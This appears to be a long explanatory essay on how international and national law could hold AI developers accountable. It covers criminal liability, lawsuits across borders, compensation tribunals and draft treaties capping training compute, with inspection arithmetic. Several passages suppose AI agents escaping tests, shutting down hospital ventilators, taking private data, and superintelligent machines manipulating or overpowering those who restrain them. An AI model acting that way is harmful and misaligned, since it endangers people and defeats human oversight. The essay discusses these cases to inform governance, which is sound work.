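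Developers who knowingly help criminals face greater legal risk. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and he knew the SS was using it to kill people. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. But if a group commits the crime, someone who contributes intentionally can be liable if they know what the group intends.

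On 3 December 2025, the court's prosecutor issued a policy applying these rules to computers. The American Society of International Law calls it the first major response of its kind by an international prosecutor. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* says companies that supply AI tools to armed forces should consider the risk of complicity.

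The policy may not help much with machines that act unexpectedly. In its *Position Paper* on an earlier draft, the ICCBA, an association of lawyers who practise at the court, welcomed the inclusion of AI but found that intent and command responsibility remained unsettled for opaque systems. In comments summarised by the NUS Centre for International Law, Florentina Pircher says it is also difficult to trace conduct in cyberspace to a particular person.

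### A robot weapon that kills civilians

Autonomous weapons are a good test of these rules because attacking civilians in war can be a war crime. Suppose an army launches a drone that chooses its own targets, and the drone bombs a crowded market. Human Rights Watch considered who could be held responsible for such an attack. The drone cannot have criminal intent. The operator would be directly responsible only if she launched it intending to commit a crime. The programmer may not have foreseen the attack, and if several people gave the drone its instructions, each can blame the others.

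A prosecutor might turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he should have known that his forces were about to commit crimes. A civilian superior, such as the head of a laboratory, must have known this or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Both must have had effective control over their subordinates and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes.

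Human Rights Watch expects the doctrine to fail for four reasons:

- A machine cannot form criminal intent, so no subordinate has committed a crime.
- The commander may not know enough. It is unclear, for example, whether one drone's mistake would put him on notice about every drone of the same model.
- He cannot punish a drone, and it may act too fast for him to stop it.
- If communications break down, he may have no effective control at all.

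The first reason depends on treating the drone as a soldier. If the drone is treated as a weapon instead, a court can examine the commander's own decision to launch it. In 2007 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb with a weapon too inaccurate to hit specific targets there. A commander who sent a drone into a city knowing that it could not tell soldiers from civilians would be in a similar position.

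Criminal responsibility is hard to decide when a drone usually chooses correctly. Gaeta observes that its commander normally does not intend a war crime and only accepts the risk that the machine will choose wrongly, and she asks whether this makes him a war criminal. The answer may depend on the court. The Yugoslav tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter. There is therefore a gap in criminal responsibility, though it is narrower than Human Rights Watch suggests.

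The drone's developer is harder to convict than its commander, because he may have finished his work in peacetime, years earlier, without knowing where the drone would be used. Suing him may also fail because, as Human Rights Watch explains, American law protects military contractors that followed government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Human Rights Watch accepts that the state using the weapon could be held responsible relatively easily, but it wants a treaty banning such weapons because compensation without a finding of fault does not condemn anyone.

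States could instead add a crime with a less demanding mental element. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed that the International Criminal Court try ecocide. A panel of lawyers had defined ecocide as certain acts committed by someone who knows they are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is also widespread or long-term. A similar crime for AI might cover the laboratory head who accepted a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, if judges considered that chance substantial. But if a member state rejected the amendment, the court could not try that state's citizens for the new crime, or anyone who committed it on that state's territory.

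### Companies

Prosecutors often cannot find one person who knew enough to be guilty. At OpenAI, for example, different teams had seen different warnings before the July attack. Convicting the company could deal with this problem, but the International Criminal Court has no power to try companies. France proposed giving it that power during the 1998 negotiations, but many countries' own laws did not recognise crimes by companies, and the delegates did not reach agreement.

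Most other international courts cannot try companies either. Only states can appear as parties before the International Court of Justice, and the regional human rights courts hear complaints against governments. The Nuremberg judges justified punishing individuals by saying that international crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". They were rejecting the argument that only states could break international law, so the phrase is weak evidence that companies can never be defendants.

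Companies can already be defendants in exceptional cases, where a treaty or contract allows it. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon fined a newspaper company €6,000 for contempt after it published details of confidential witnesses. Seabed mining companies can appear before a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal in disputes about their contracts. Foreign investors are usually the claimants in international arbitration against states, but in 2017 arbitrators ordered the oil company Burlington to pay Ecuador about $42 million for environmental and other damage.

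National courts already try companies. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty in New York to supporting terrorist groups in Syria and agreed to pay about $778 million. A government could outlaw reckless testing and prosecute developers who break that law in its own courts. It could not easily try a foreign company that had no property or staff in the country.

### Machines as defendants

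In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission to examine a special legal status for robots, among other options. Under this status, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Victims would then have a defendant even if no human had been careless.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots and that no existing form of legal personality suited them. A robot with the status of a human would acquire human rights, they said, and one with the status of a company would still need people to represent and direct it. The argument about robots' abilities is weaker now that agents have escaped from their tests, but the argument about legal status does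 not depend on those abilities. In 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, also concludes that most states could make a machine a legal person but should not do so now. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, with human guardians. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, and the judgment would be an "empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable if they used it to commit fraud, but Chesterman fears that legal personality for machines would give developers another shield from liability.

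A legislature could require each machine to have money of its own. Roman masters sometimes let a slave trade with a separate fund, and creditors' claims against the master were often limited to that fund. Suppose a machine had to hold €10 million. A victim who lost €2 million could recover the full loss, but a group that lost €1 billion would recover only 1% of its losses unless it could also sue the developer. Compulsory insurance could provide the same money without making the machine a legal person. Chesterman prefers to require financial security from the people responsible for the machine.

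Ordering the machine to stop would also achieve nothing if it could disobey. Chesterman points out that licences, liability and sanctions all rely on the state's power to compel, but a superintelligent machine might predict attempts to restrain it or manipulate the people making them. If the machine held digital currency, a judge could award it to a victim but might be unable to seize it without the password.

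Courts can act against a thing without treating it as a person. In maritime law, a judge can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for damage it caused. A judge could likewise order the seizure of servers that hold a dangerous model. If copies had spread, the court could give orders to the companies hosting them. In 2010 an American court helped Microsoft disable a network of infected computers by ordering an internet registry to cut off 277 web addresses, although nobody had identified the people who ran the network. These measures work only while the machine depends on companies that courts have jurisdiction over.

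Chesterman sets out four options for the law. States could declare that only humans and their institutions can be legal persons, ban machines that are self-aware or copy themselves, or let machines act for people but never in their own name. They could also agree on an international charter to stop one state's decision from destabilising the others. The charter would matter because Chesterman expects other states to recognise a machine that one state had made a legal person, much as they recognise foreign companies. Developers might then register their machines wherever the rules protected them best.

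### Disputes between states

Australia could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without American consent. A state can consent in a treaty, in an agreement about a single dispute, or in a general declaration that it accepts the court's jurisdiction. Fewer than half of United Nations members have made such a declaration, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Australia has made one, but the United States withdrew its declaration in 1985, after the court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about the contras.

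A state that loses at the International Court of Justice must comply with the judgment, and the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it. Nicaragua did so in 1986 after winning its case against the United States, which vetoed the resolution. The court is therefore of little use against a permanent member of the Council that refuses to pay. The General Assembly could ask the court for a non-binding advisory opinion on AI without American consent.

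Arbitration also requires consent, though the states can choose the judges and write the rules. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that captured or sank dozens of merchant ships for the Confederacy. British officials had been warned about the ship but acted too late to stop it from leaving. In 1871 Britain and the United States signed a treaty that sent the dispute to arbitrators and defined how much care a neutral government had to take. Britain denied that these rules had been law when the ship sailed but agreed to be judged by them. It lost and paid $15.5 million.

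The *Alabama* claims resemble a complaint about a private developer more closely than most later cases do. Australia and the United States could make an agreement like the one Britain and the United States made over those claims, which would settle whether due diligence applies to computer intrusions and what precautions it requires. The United States would need a reason to sign. Britain signed because it wanted better relations with a growing power and feared that other countries might build warships for its enemies. A government whose computers are vulnerable to foreign machines may have a similar interest in a strict rule.

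States can also consent before any dispute arises. China did so when it joined the Law of the Sea Convention, so the arbitrators in the South China Sea case could rule against it even though it refused to take part. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, but China's rejection of that ruling shows that such a clause does little to guarantee that a powerful state will comply.

### One patient's claim

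Most victims would have to use national courts. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and shuts down ventilators in a Madrid hospital. A patient survives with brain damage and wants €3 million from the developer.

A person harmed in Spain can sue the developer there. The Spanish court would normally apply Spanish law, because under European rules the law of the place of damage usually governs the claim, but it must also take account of the safety rules where the developer acted. If the developer does not appear, the court could give judgment in its absence.

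She can also sue in California, where the company has its headquarters, but a judge there may decide that the case should be heard in Spain. In 1991 the Supreme Court of California upheld orders suspending lawsuits by Swedish and Norwegian families over heart valves made in the state, so that the cases could proceed in Scandinavia. The manufacturer had promised to accept the Scandinavian courts' jurisdiction, produce its evidence and pay any final judgment. The patient's lawyers should ask for the same promises. If the Californian judge kept the case, the court would compare Spain's and California's interests to decide which law applied.

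International law would probably not give her an additional claim in an American court. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear certain lawsuits by foreigners over breaches of international law. From 1980, human rights lawyers used it against torturers, and later against companies. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, used it to sue the American technology company Cisco, alleging that it had designed a surveillance system that helped China find and torture them.

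In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), decided on 23 June, the US Supreme Court ended the plaintiffs' claims under the Alien Tort Statute. It held by six votes to three that judges may not create new rights to sue for breaches of international norms. It left open only claims for three offences known in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating the rights of ambassadors, and breaching a promise of safe passage. Earlier rulings had barred claims over conduct abroad and claims against foreign companies.

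In the Cisco case, the majority reasoned that creating rights to sue is a task for Congress and that such cases can disrupt foreign policy. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the decision shut out virtually every future victim. The decision also removes a bargaining tool, since the majority noted that few plaintiffs had won final judgments under the statute but many more had obtained large settlements. Ordinary negligence claims do not depend on this statute, so the Madrid patient could still bring one.

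The main advantage of suing in California is that its courts can order a developer to hand over evidence before trial, though they can protect trade secrets. If the patient sues in Madrid, she can ask an American federal court to order the company to produce evidence for use there. The judge may refuse, for instance if the Spanish court could order the company to produce it.

A criminal investigation may give the victim another way to get the evidence. Spain punishes serious negligence that injures someone, and the victim can join the prosecution and claim compensation in it. Prosecutors could use the Budapest Convention. Just Security says it has 81 parties, including the United States, and covers any offence involving electronic evidence. Prosecutors would still have to identify a person who had been seriously negligent.

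### Collecting the money abroad

Suppose the patient wins €3 million in Madrid and the developer refuses to pay. The judgment is enforceable throughout the European Union, so she can pursue property the developer owns there, such as its shares in an Irish subsidiary. If that is not enough, she must ask a court in California to enforce it.

No treaty requires the Californian court to enforce the Spanish judgment. State law generally allows it to enforce foreign awards of compensation, but the judge would check whether the Spanish court had a fair basis for jurisdiction over the company. If the company took part in the Spanish trial, that would normally be enough. If it did not, American judges usually look for a link that the defendant itself created with the country. The company could say that it never aimed anything at Spain and that the agent chose the hospital. Losing control of the agent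 could thus help the company resist enforcement, even if the Spanish court had found it negligent. The patient could reply that a company that connects an agent to the internet must expect it to reach other countries, but the outcome is uncertain.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention could make foreign judgments easier to enforce, but few countries outside Europe have joined. According to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, in the Dutch government's Verdragenbank treaty database, the United States and Russia have signed but not ratified it, and China is not listed. It is in force for the European Union except Denmark, and for Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019* lists 33 parties, which appears to include 26 EU members separately.

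The Convention might not help even if the laboratory were in London. Under its text, reproduced in *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024), a judgment for physical injury qualifies if the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment, wherever the harm occurred. The developer would argue that its careless act took place in London, so a judgment from Madrid does not qualify. The patient might answer that the direct cause was the agent's interference with the ventilators in Madrid. But the agent is not a legal person, and a British judge might refuse to treat its interference as an act.

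Her Spanish judgment could also qualify if the developer argued the case in Madrid without contesting the court's jurisdiction, or if the claim arose from the activities of its Spanish branch. She could avoid the dispute by suing in London, since a judgment from the defendant's home country qualifies. This rule suits developers, who can defend themselves at home, and burdens victims abroad.

Other provisions would limit its use after AI accidents:

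- The rule on harm to victims covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, so a company that lost only data or money could not rely on it.
- Courts may refuse to enforce punitive damages, on which Weil's scheme depends.
- An interim order is not a judgment under the Convention. An emergency order to shut down a machine would therefore have no force abroad under this treaty, although a final order might.
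- A country can exclude a specific matter in which it has a strong interest. A state with a large AI industry might try to exclude AI accidents.

Enforcing a judgment can take many years. Villagers in Ecuador sued the oil company Texaco in New York in 1993 over pollution in the Amazon. American courts sent the case to Ecuador, where the villagers eventually won about $9.5 billion from Chevron, which had merged with Texaco. Chevron had almost no property left in Ecuador, so the villagers tried to collect in other countries. In 2014 a New York judge found that their lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud, including bribery, and barred them from enforcing it in the United States. Attempts to enforce it in Canada, Brazil and Argentina also failed. A judgment obtained without fraud would have a better chance, but a developer could still make the Madrid patient fight in several countries.

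If a government had run the test, she would also face state immunity, which prevents most lawsuits against one state in another's courts. In 2017 an American appeal court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected a man's computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the wrong took place abroad. An English judge took the opposite view in 2022 and let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. A victim's chances against a state laboratory therefore depend partly on where the machine causes harm.

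### A special tribunal

A special tribunal could avoid some of these difficulties, but it would need power over the defendant, usable evidence and money to pay awards. The Norwegian judge Stein Schjølberg called for an international criminal tribunal for cyberspace more than a decade ago, but states have not created one. A criminal tribunal for AI would also need a new crime, because existing crimes rarely cover accidents. If it could try only people from states that joined, it might have no power over those who run the leading laboratories.

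A claims tribunal seems more useful, since most victims want compensation. States have created such tribunals when they had access to one side's money. The tribunal that the United States and Iran set up in 1981 paid American claimants from an account funded with frozen Iranian assets. The United Nations Compensation Commission later paid about $52 billion to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, mostly from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. It processed more than two million claims, many by standard methods without individual hearings. A program that damaged thousands of businesses would produce claims that could be processed in the same way.

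Both bodies were set up after a political crisis, when other governments already controlled the debtor's money. An AI tribunal would need contributions or insurance arranged in advance, as with the oil funds.

Arbitration with the companies may be easier to arrange than a new court. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 private clothing companies signed a binding safety agreement with trade unions. The unions later took two of the companies to arbitration in The Hague for failing to make their suppliers fix dangers quickly enough, and did not need a government to sue on the workers' behalf. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million.

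Governments could make developers accept arbitration as a condition of a licence or of selling in a large market. Victims would need an express right to bring claims because they would not have signed the arbitration agreement. Awards would be easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, because more than 170 states, including the United States and China, belong to a 1958 treaty on enforcing arbitration awards. Some of these states apply the treaty only to commercial disputes, so the agreement should state that these claims count as commercial. The arbitrators could include engineers, and the licence could require the developer to keep its records and hand them over.

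Like other conditions on market access, this one would not bind a military laboratory or one that sold nothing in that market. Arbitrators also have no police and usually cannot give orders to companies that did not agree to arbitration. If a machine had escaped and its developer could no longer stop it, arbitrators could still award compensation, but someone else would have to order the hosting companies to switch off the copies.

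## Treaties that would place duties on developers in advance

Arbitrators can award compensation after a machine escapes, but they cannot undo the escape, so many campaigners want developers to have legal duties before they train the machine. A treaty normally creates such duties through governments. For example, under the "Chips for Peace" plan in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, states would commit to regulating the development and deployment of frontier AI (the most advanced models) within their borders.

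### From a treaty to a laboratory

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which nearly every state has joined, already works this way. Its members promise one another not to make or keep chemical weapons. Each member must pass a criminal law that extends the ban to people and companies on its territory, and must declare the factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit some of those factories, many of which are private. A country's own courts punish factory managers who break its law.

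For AI, the equivalent law would require a developer to get a licence before a large training run. Inspectors would check the data centre, and a developer who trained a model without a licence would face a fine or prosecution. If the developer's government ratifies the treaty but never hires inspectors, the developer can carry on as before, and the other members can complain only to that government.

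An American licensing law would also have to comply with the Constitution, which takes precedence over treaties. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not the model's weights. They think a rule making AI research classified would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before publication. American courts rarely allow such orders. A licence for training runs would probably be legally safer, because it regulates what a company does with its chips and leaves its researchers free to publish.

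Governments can already stop some developers without a treaty. Miotti recalls that when Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its Mythos model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic had to disable both. A treaty would oblige governments to use this power, and other countries could insist that they do so.

### Three drafts compared

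*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the most complete text, a treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. It measures compute (processing power) in arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and suggests a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let development continue under strict oversight. MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence and relies on a coalition led by the United States and China.

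| | Miotti and Wasil | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 10²¹ operations for regulation, 10²⁴ for a ban | A compute threshold | 10²² operations for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban |
| **Duty on developers** | Prove that they follow safeguards; above the cap, do not train, deploy or possess the model | Accept audits of models, information security and governance | Train under monitoring; above the cap, do not train; do no research towards superintelligence |
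| **Verification** | States report large stocks of chips and negotiate rules for inspections | A network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits | Inspectors track chips and check their use |
| **Sanction** | No penalty; states report suspects to the UN Security Council | The network can pause development | Members can act against violators, in extreme cases by force |
| **Way out** | An agency can lift the cap; a state can leave on six months' notice | Developers continue if the risks are acceptable | The halt ends when development can proceed safely |

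The 2023 draft defines an operation as a calculation with 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the cap would hardly apply to them. But the draft bans the use and possession of models above the cap as well as their development. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times the cap. A state that joined would have to take most of today's leading chatbots off the market.

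The draft is also weak on enforcement. It would take effect after only two ratifications, so two small countries could bring it into force without affecting any leading developer. It gives no court the power to settle disputes, and the United States and China could veto any Security Council action against their own companies.

The withdrawal clause resembles the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving that treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A state that gave notice under the AI draft could spend the six-month notice period preparing its chips and data, then start training the day its withdrawal took effect.

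Other proposals set different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²³ operations from the researcher Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and others, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. They point out that international proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislators have. The European Union chose 10²⁵, and an order President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

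### One training run under a compute cap

Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words in its training text. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is three times the 2023 draft's cap, so the developer's government would have to prohibit the run. The same model would fall below the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

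The cap weakens as algorithms improve, because the developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If this continued, the run would need 3 × 10²⁴ × 2^(−t/8) operations after t months.

| Months after the treaty takes effect | Operations needed for the same ability | Cap needed to keep banning it |
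|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 12 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 24 | 3.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 36 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²² |

If the cap stayed at 10²⁴, the developer could lawfully train a model with the banned ability after about 13 months. Epoch AI's estimate for each halving ranges from roughly five to 14 months, so the wait could be between eight and 22 months. The wait would be shorter if AI sped up the search for better algorithms.

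To address this problem, the 2023 draft would have its members review the cap one year after the treaty took effect and at least once a year after that. On these figures, the planned model would still be just over the cap at the first review, but would become legal a month later unless the members agreed on a lower cap. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". A conference of states could hardly work that fast, so the treaty would have to let a technical body change the cap.

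Training compute also does not account for everything that makes a model capable. Developers improve models after the main training run, and many models give better answers when they use more compute per answer. Researchers disagree on whether a threshold should count this additional compute. If it does not, a developer can train a model just below the threshold and add much of its ability later.

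### What inspectors could find

Compute is easier to police than data or algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large training runs need big data centres, and excludable because a government can withhold chips from a developer, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. It is quantifiable because inspectors can measure how much computing a group of chips can do.

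*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case for international inspections. Its argument assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute and that the facilities involved will be too large and expensive to hide.

The lower the cap, the smaller the hidden facility that could break it. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or about 10²¹ in a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 100,000 of these chips busy for a month, and a run of 10²⁴ would need about 1,000. To enforce the reduced cap of 4.4 × 10²² after three years, inspectors would have to find about 40 chips, which fit in one room. A stricter cap is therefore harder to enforce, and newer chips make the hidden facility smaller still.

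MIRI's draft addresses this by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so a secret developer would have to combine many small groups to finish sooner. But monitoring at this level would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from a dispute in early 1963 over inspections for nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but left underground tests legal. An AI treaty could end in a similar compromise that limits data centres large enough for satellites to see but not smaller ones.

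Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some cheats. In the example of the two rival states, each gets 3 points if both hold back, and a state that races alone gets 4. If inspectors catch a state racing in secret, the other starts racing too and both get 1. If the chance of detection is q, a cheat can expect 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q points, which is less than the 3 points for holding back when q is more than one third. If a secret winner would dominate the world and get 10 points, q would have to be more than seven ninths, or about 78%, to make cheating worse than holding back.

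How much a state could gain from leading in AI is central to the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Both can be right, because a larger potential gain increases both the damage from a race and the temptation to cheat.

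Inspectors may also learn a company's or an army's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses a possible remedy called confidential computing, which lets a chip produce evidence of what program it ran without revealing the data. It also considers how states could check each other's hardware and code. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. The equipment would be useful in a treaty only if both governments were satisfied that it reports accurately and does not leak secrets.

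### The case for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement does not specify who would decide when these conditions had been met.

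Miotti argues for a ban on superintelligent machines. People control even the most destructive weapons, he says, but a superintelligent machine would pursue its own objectives and could overpower a country's security institutions. He sees no technical way to keep people in charge of it, and he thinks research on control is falling further behind. A test before release would therefore come too late, because the machine would already exist.

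The argument is strong if his view of the research is right. Someone who expects researchers to find a reliable method within a few years has more reason to prefer a pause until they do. Miotti's 2023 draft would allow such a pause, because an international agency could lift the cap if there were compelling evidence of safety.

A ban also needs a definition that a court can apply. The 2023 draft defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. No prosecutor could test an unfinished model against that definition, and a developer could truthfully say that it did not know how capable the model would become. The drafts therefore add a limit on compute.

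In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different way to enforce a pause. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, chip factories would stop making chips that can train new models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training. Manufacturers could also set these chips to run only approved models. The plan depends on the few companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips, because these companies are easier to supervise than thousands of programmers. Governments would still have to deal with the training chips already in data centres.

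A long pause also gives algorithms time to improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. A training run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would then take about 3 × 10²¹, which three H100s could complete in a month. The real improvement would probably be much smaller, because researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms and the pause would prevent those. But this risk is why MIRI would restrict research as well as training. In the United States, the restrictions on research are the part of its proposal most likely to conflict with the First Amendment.

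Many people who would accept a slowdown may not want a ban. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Some in the first group worry mainly about jobs or electricity, concerns that a ban on superintelligence alone might do little to address.

### The case for conditional pacing

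Supporters of pacing want developers to continue but to slow down or stop when the danger requires it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to slow down or stop "capability restraint". He treats it as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety and a reliable way to judge risk. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but expresses his own views in the paper.

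The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends heavily on judging risk, since auditors would decide whether a developer could continue. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the tests for judging it are immature. Slightly rewording a question can significantly change a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

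With tests this weak, the burden of proof may decide the outcome. Suppose auditors find no proof that a new model is dangerous but cannot rule it out. The developer can continue if the regulator must prove danger, but must stop if it has to prove safety itself, as Miotti and Wasil want. The conditional treaty then becomes close to a ban. Luca Righetti, whose approach Scholefield and colleagues also describe, would design tests clear enough to persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Such tests would work better for misuse than for loss of control, because no one can safely run a trial in which a machine might escape.

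Amodei has proposed a simpler rule for machines that help build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in an essay of 30 November he asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time a developer could study a new frontier model but not use it to build the next one. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models, except for safety work.

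A waiting period limits the number of steps in Good's loop even if each step produces a bigger gain than the last. Suppose the first new model brings a gain of 1 and each later gain is 1.5 times the one before. A 90-day wait would allow at most four steps in a year, for a total gain of 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375, or about 8. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 steps, for a total of about 76,000. Training a model also takes time, so no developer would get near the higher figure, but the rule would matter more as training became faster. An inspector could also check a date more easily than a safety claim, although the developer might secretly use the new model during the wait.

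Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year. Such short leads also make a voluntary delay fragile. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Anthropic could lose its place among the leaders after a few more delays. Amodei also tells new recruits to let rival employers know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, so that rivals copy those practices. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but replies that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far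 from adequate.

Congress could make the waiting period binding on American developers. A treaty would have to extend it to China, whose developers could otherwise use the time to catch up.

### Who would control the controllers

Critics also fear the power these rules would create. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wants a regulator to hold a kill switch but has no plan for keeping the regulator honest. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects the largest laboratories to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) attributes similar suspicions to some political and technology leaders, but does not treat them as a reason to have no rules.

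Some treaty proposals would concentrate power further. Bilge proposes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would build the models others are forbidden to build. In a separate 2023 paper, Miotti and Wasil suggested a multinational consortium for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Such a body would need protection against capture by one government, as Castel and Castel's licensing authority would, and it might own the most powerful machine in the world.

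The 2023 treaty draft makes this problem worse by giving a single agency the job of enforcing the cap, researching highly powerful systems and deciding when they are safe enough for the cap to end. The agency's researchers might want to build the machine that its regulators are supposed to assess. Separate bodies for research and licensing would reduce this conflict of interest. But power could also become concentrated without any rules, because a single company or government could win the race to build these systems.

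### What states have accepted so far

By December 2026 no global treaty required developers to limit or test their most advanced models, though states and companies had accepted some weaker arrangements.

| Arrangement | Is it legally binding? | Does it reach developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, on states that ratify it, once it is in force | Through national law, in a way each state chooses |
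| UN scientific panel and dialogue | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | No |
| White House accord | No | Yes, companies made the pledges themselves |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Not yet, and perhaps never | Not yet |

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI and names Canada, Japan and the UK among the early signatories. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The United States signed in 2024, but signing without ratifying does not bind a state to the convention's main duties.

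The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, or when companies use it on their behalf. For other companies, a state may apply the same duties or choose different measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects national security. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless the tests could interfere with human rights. The July attack might meet that condition, since the agents took some private data. The convention sets no limit on compute and requires no licence.

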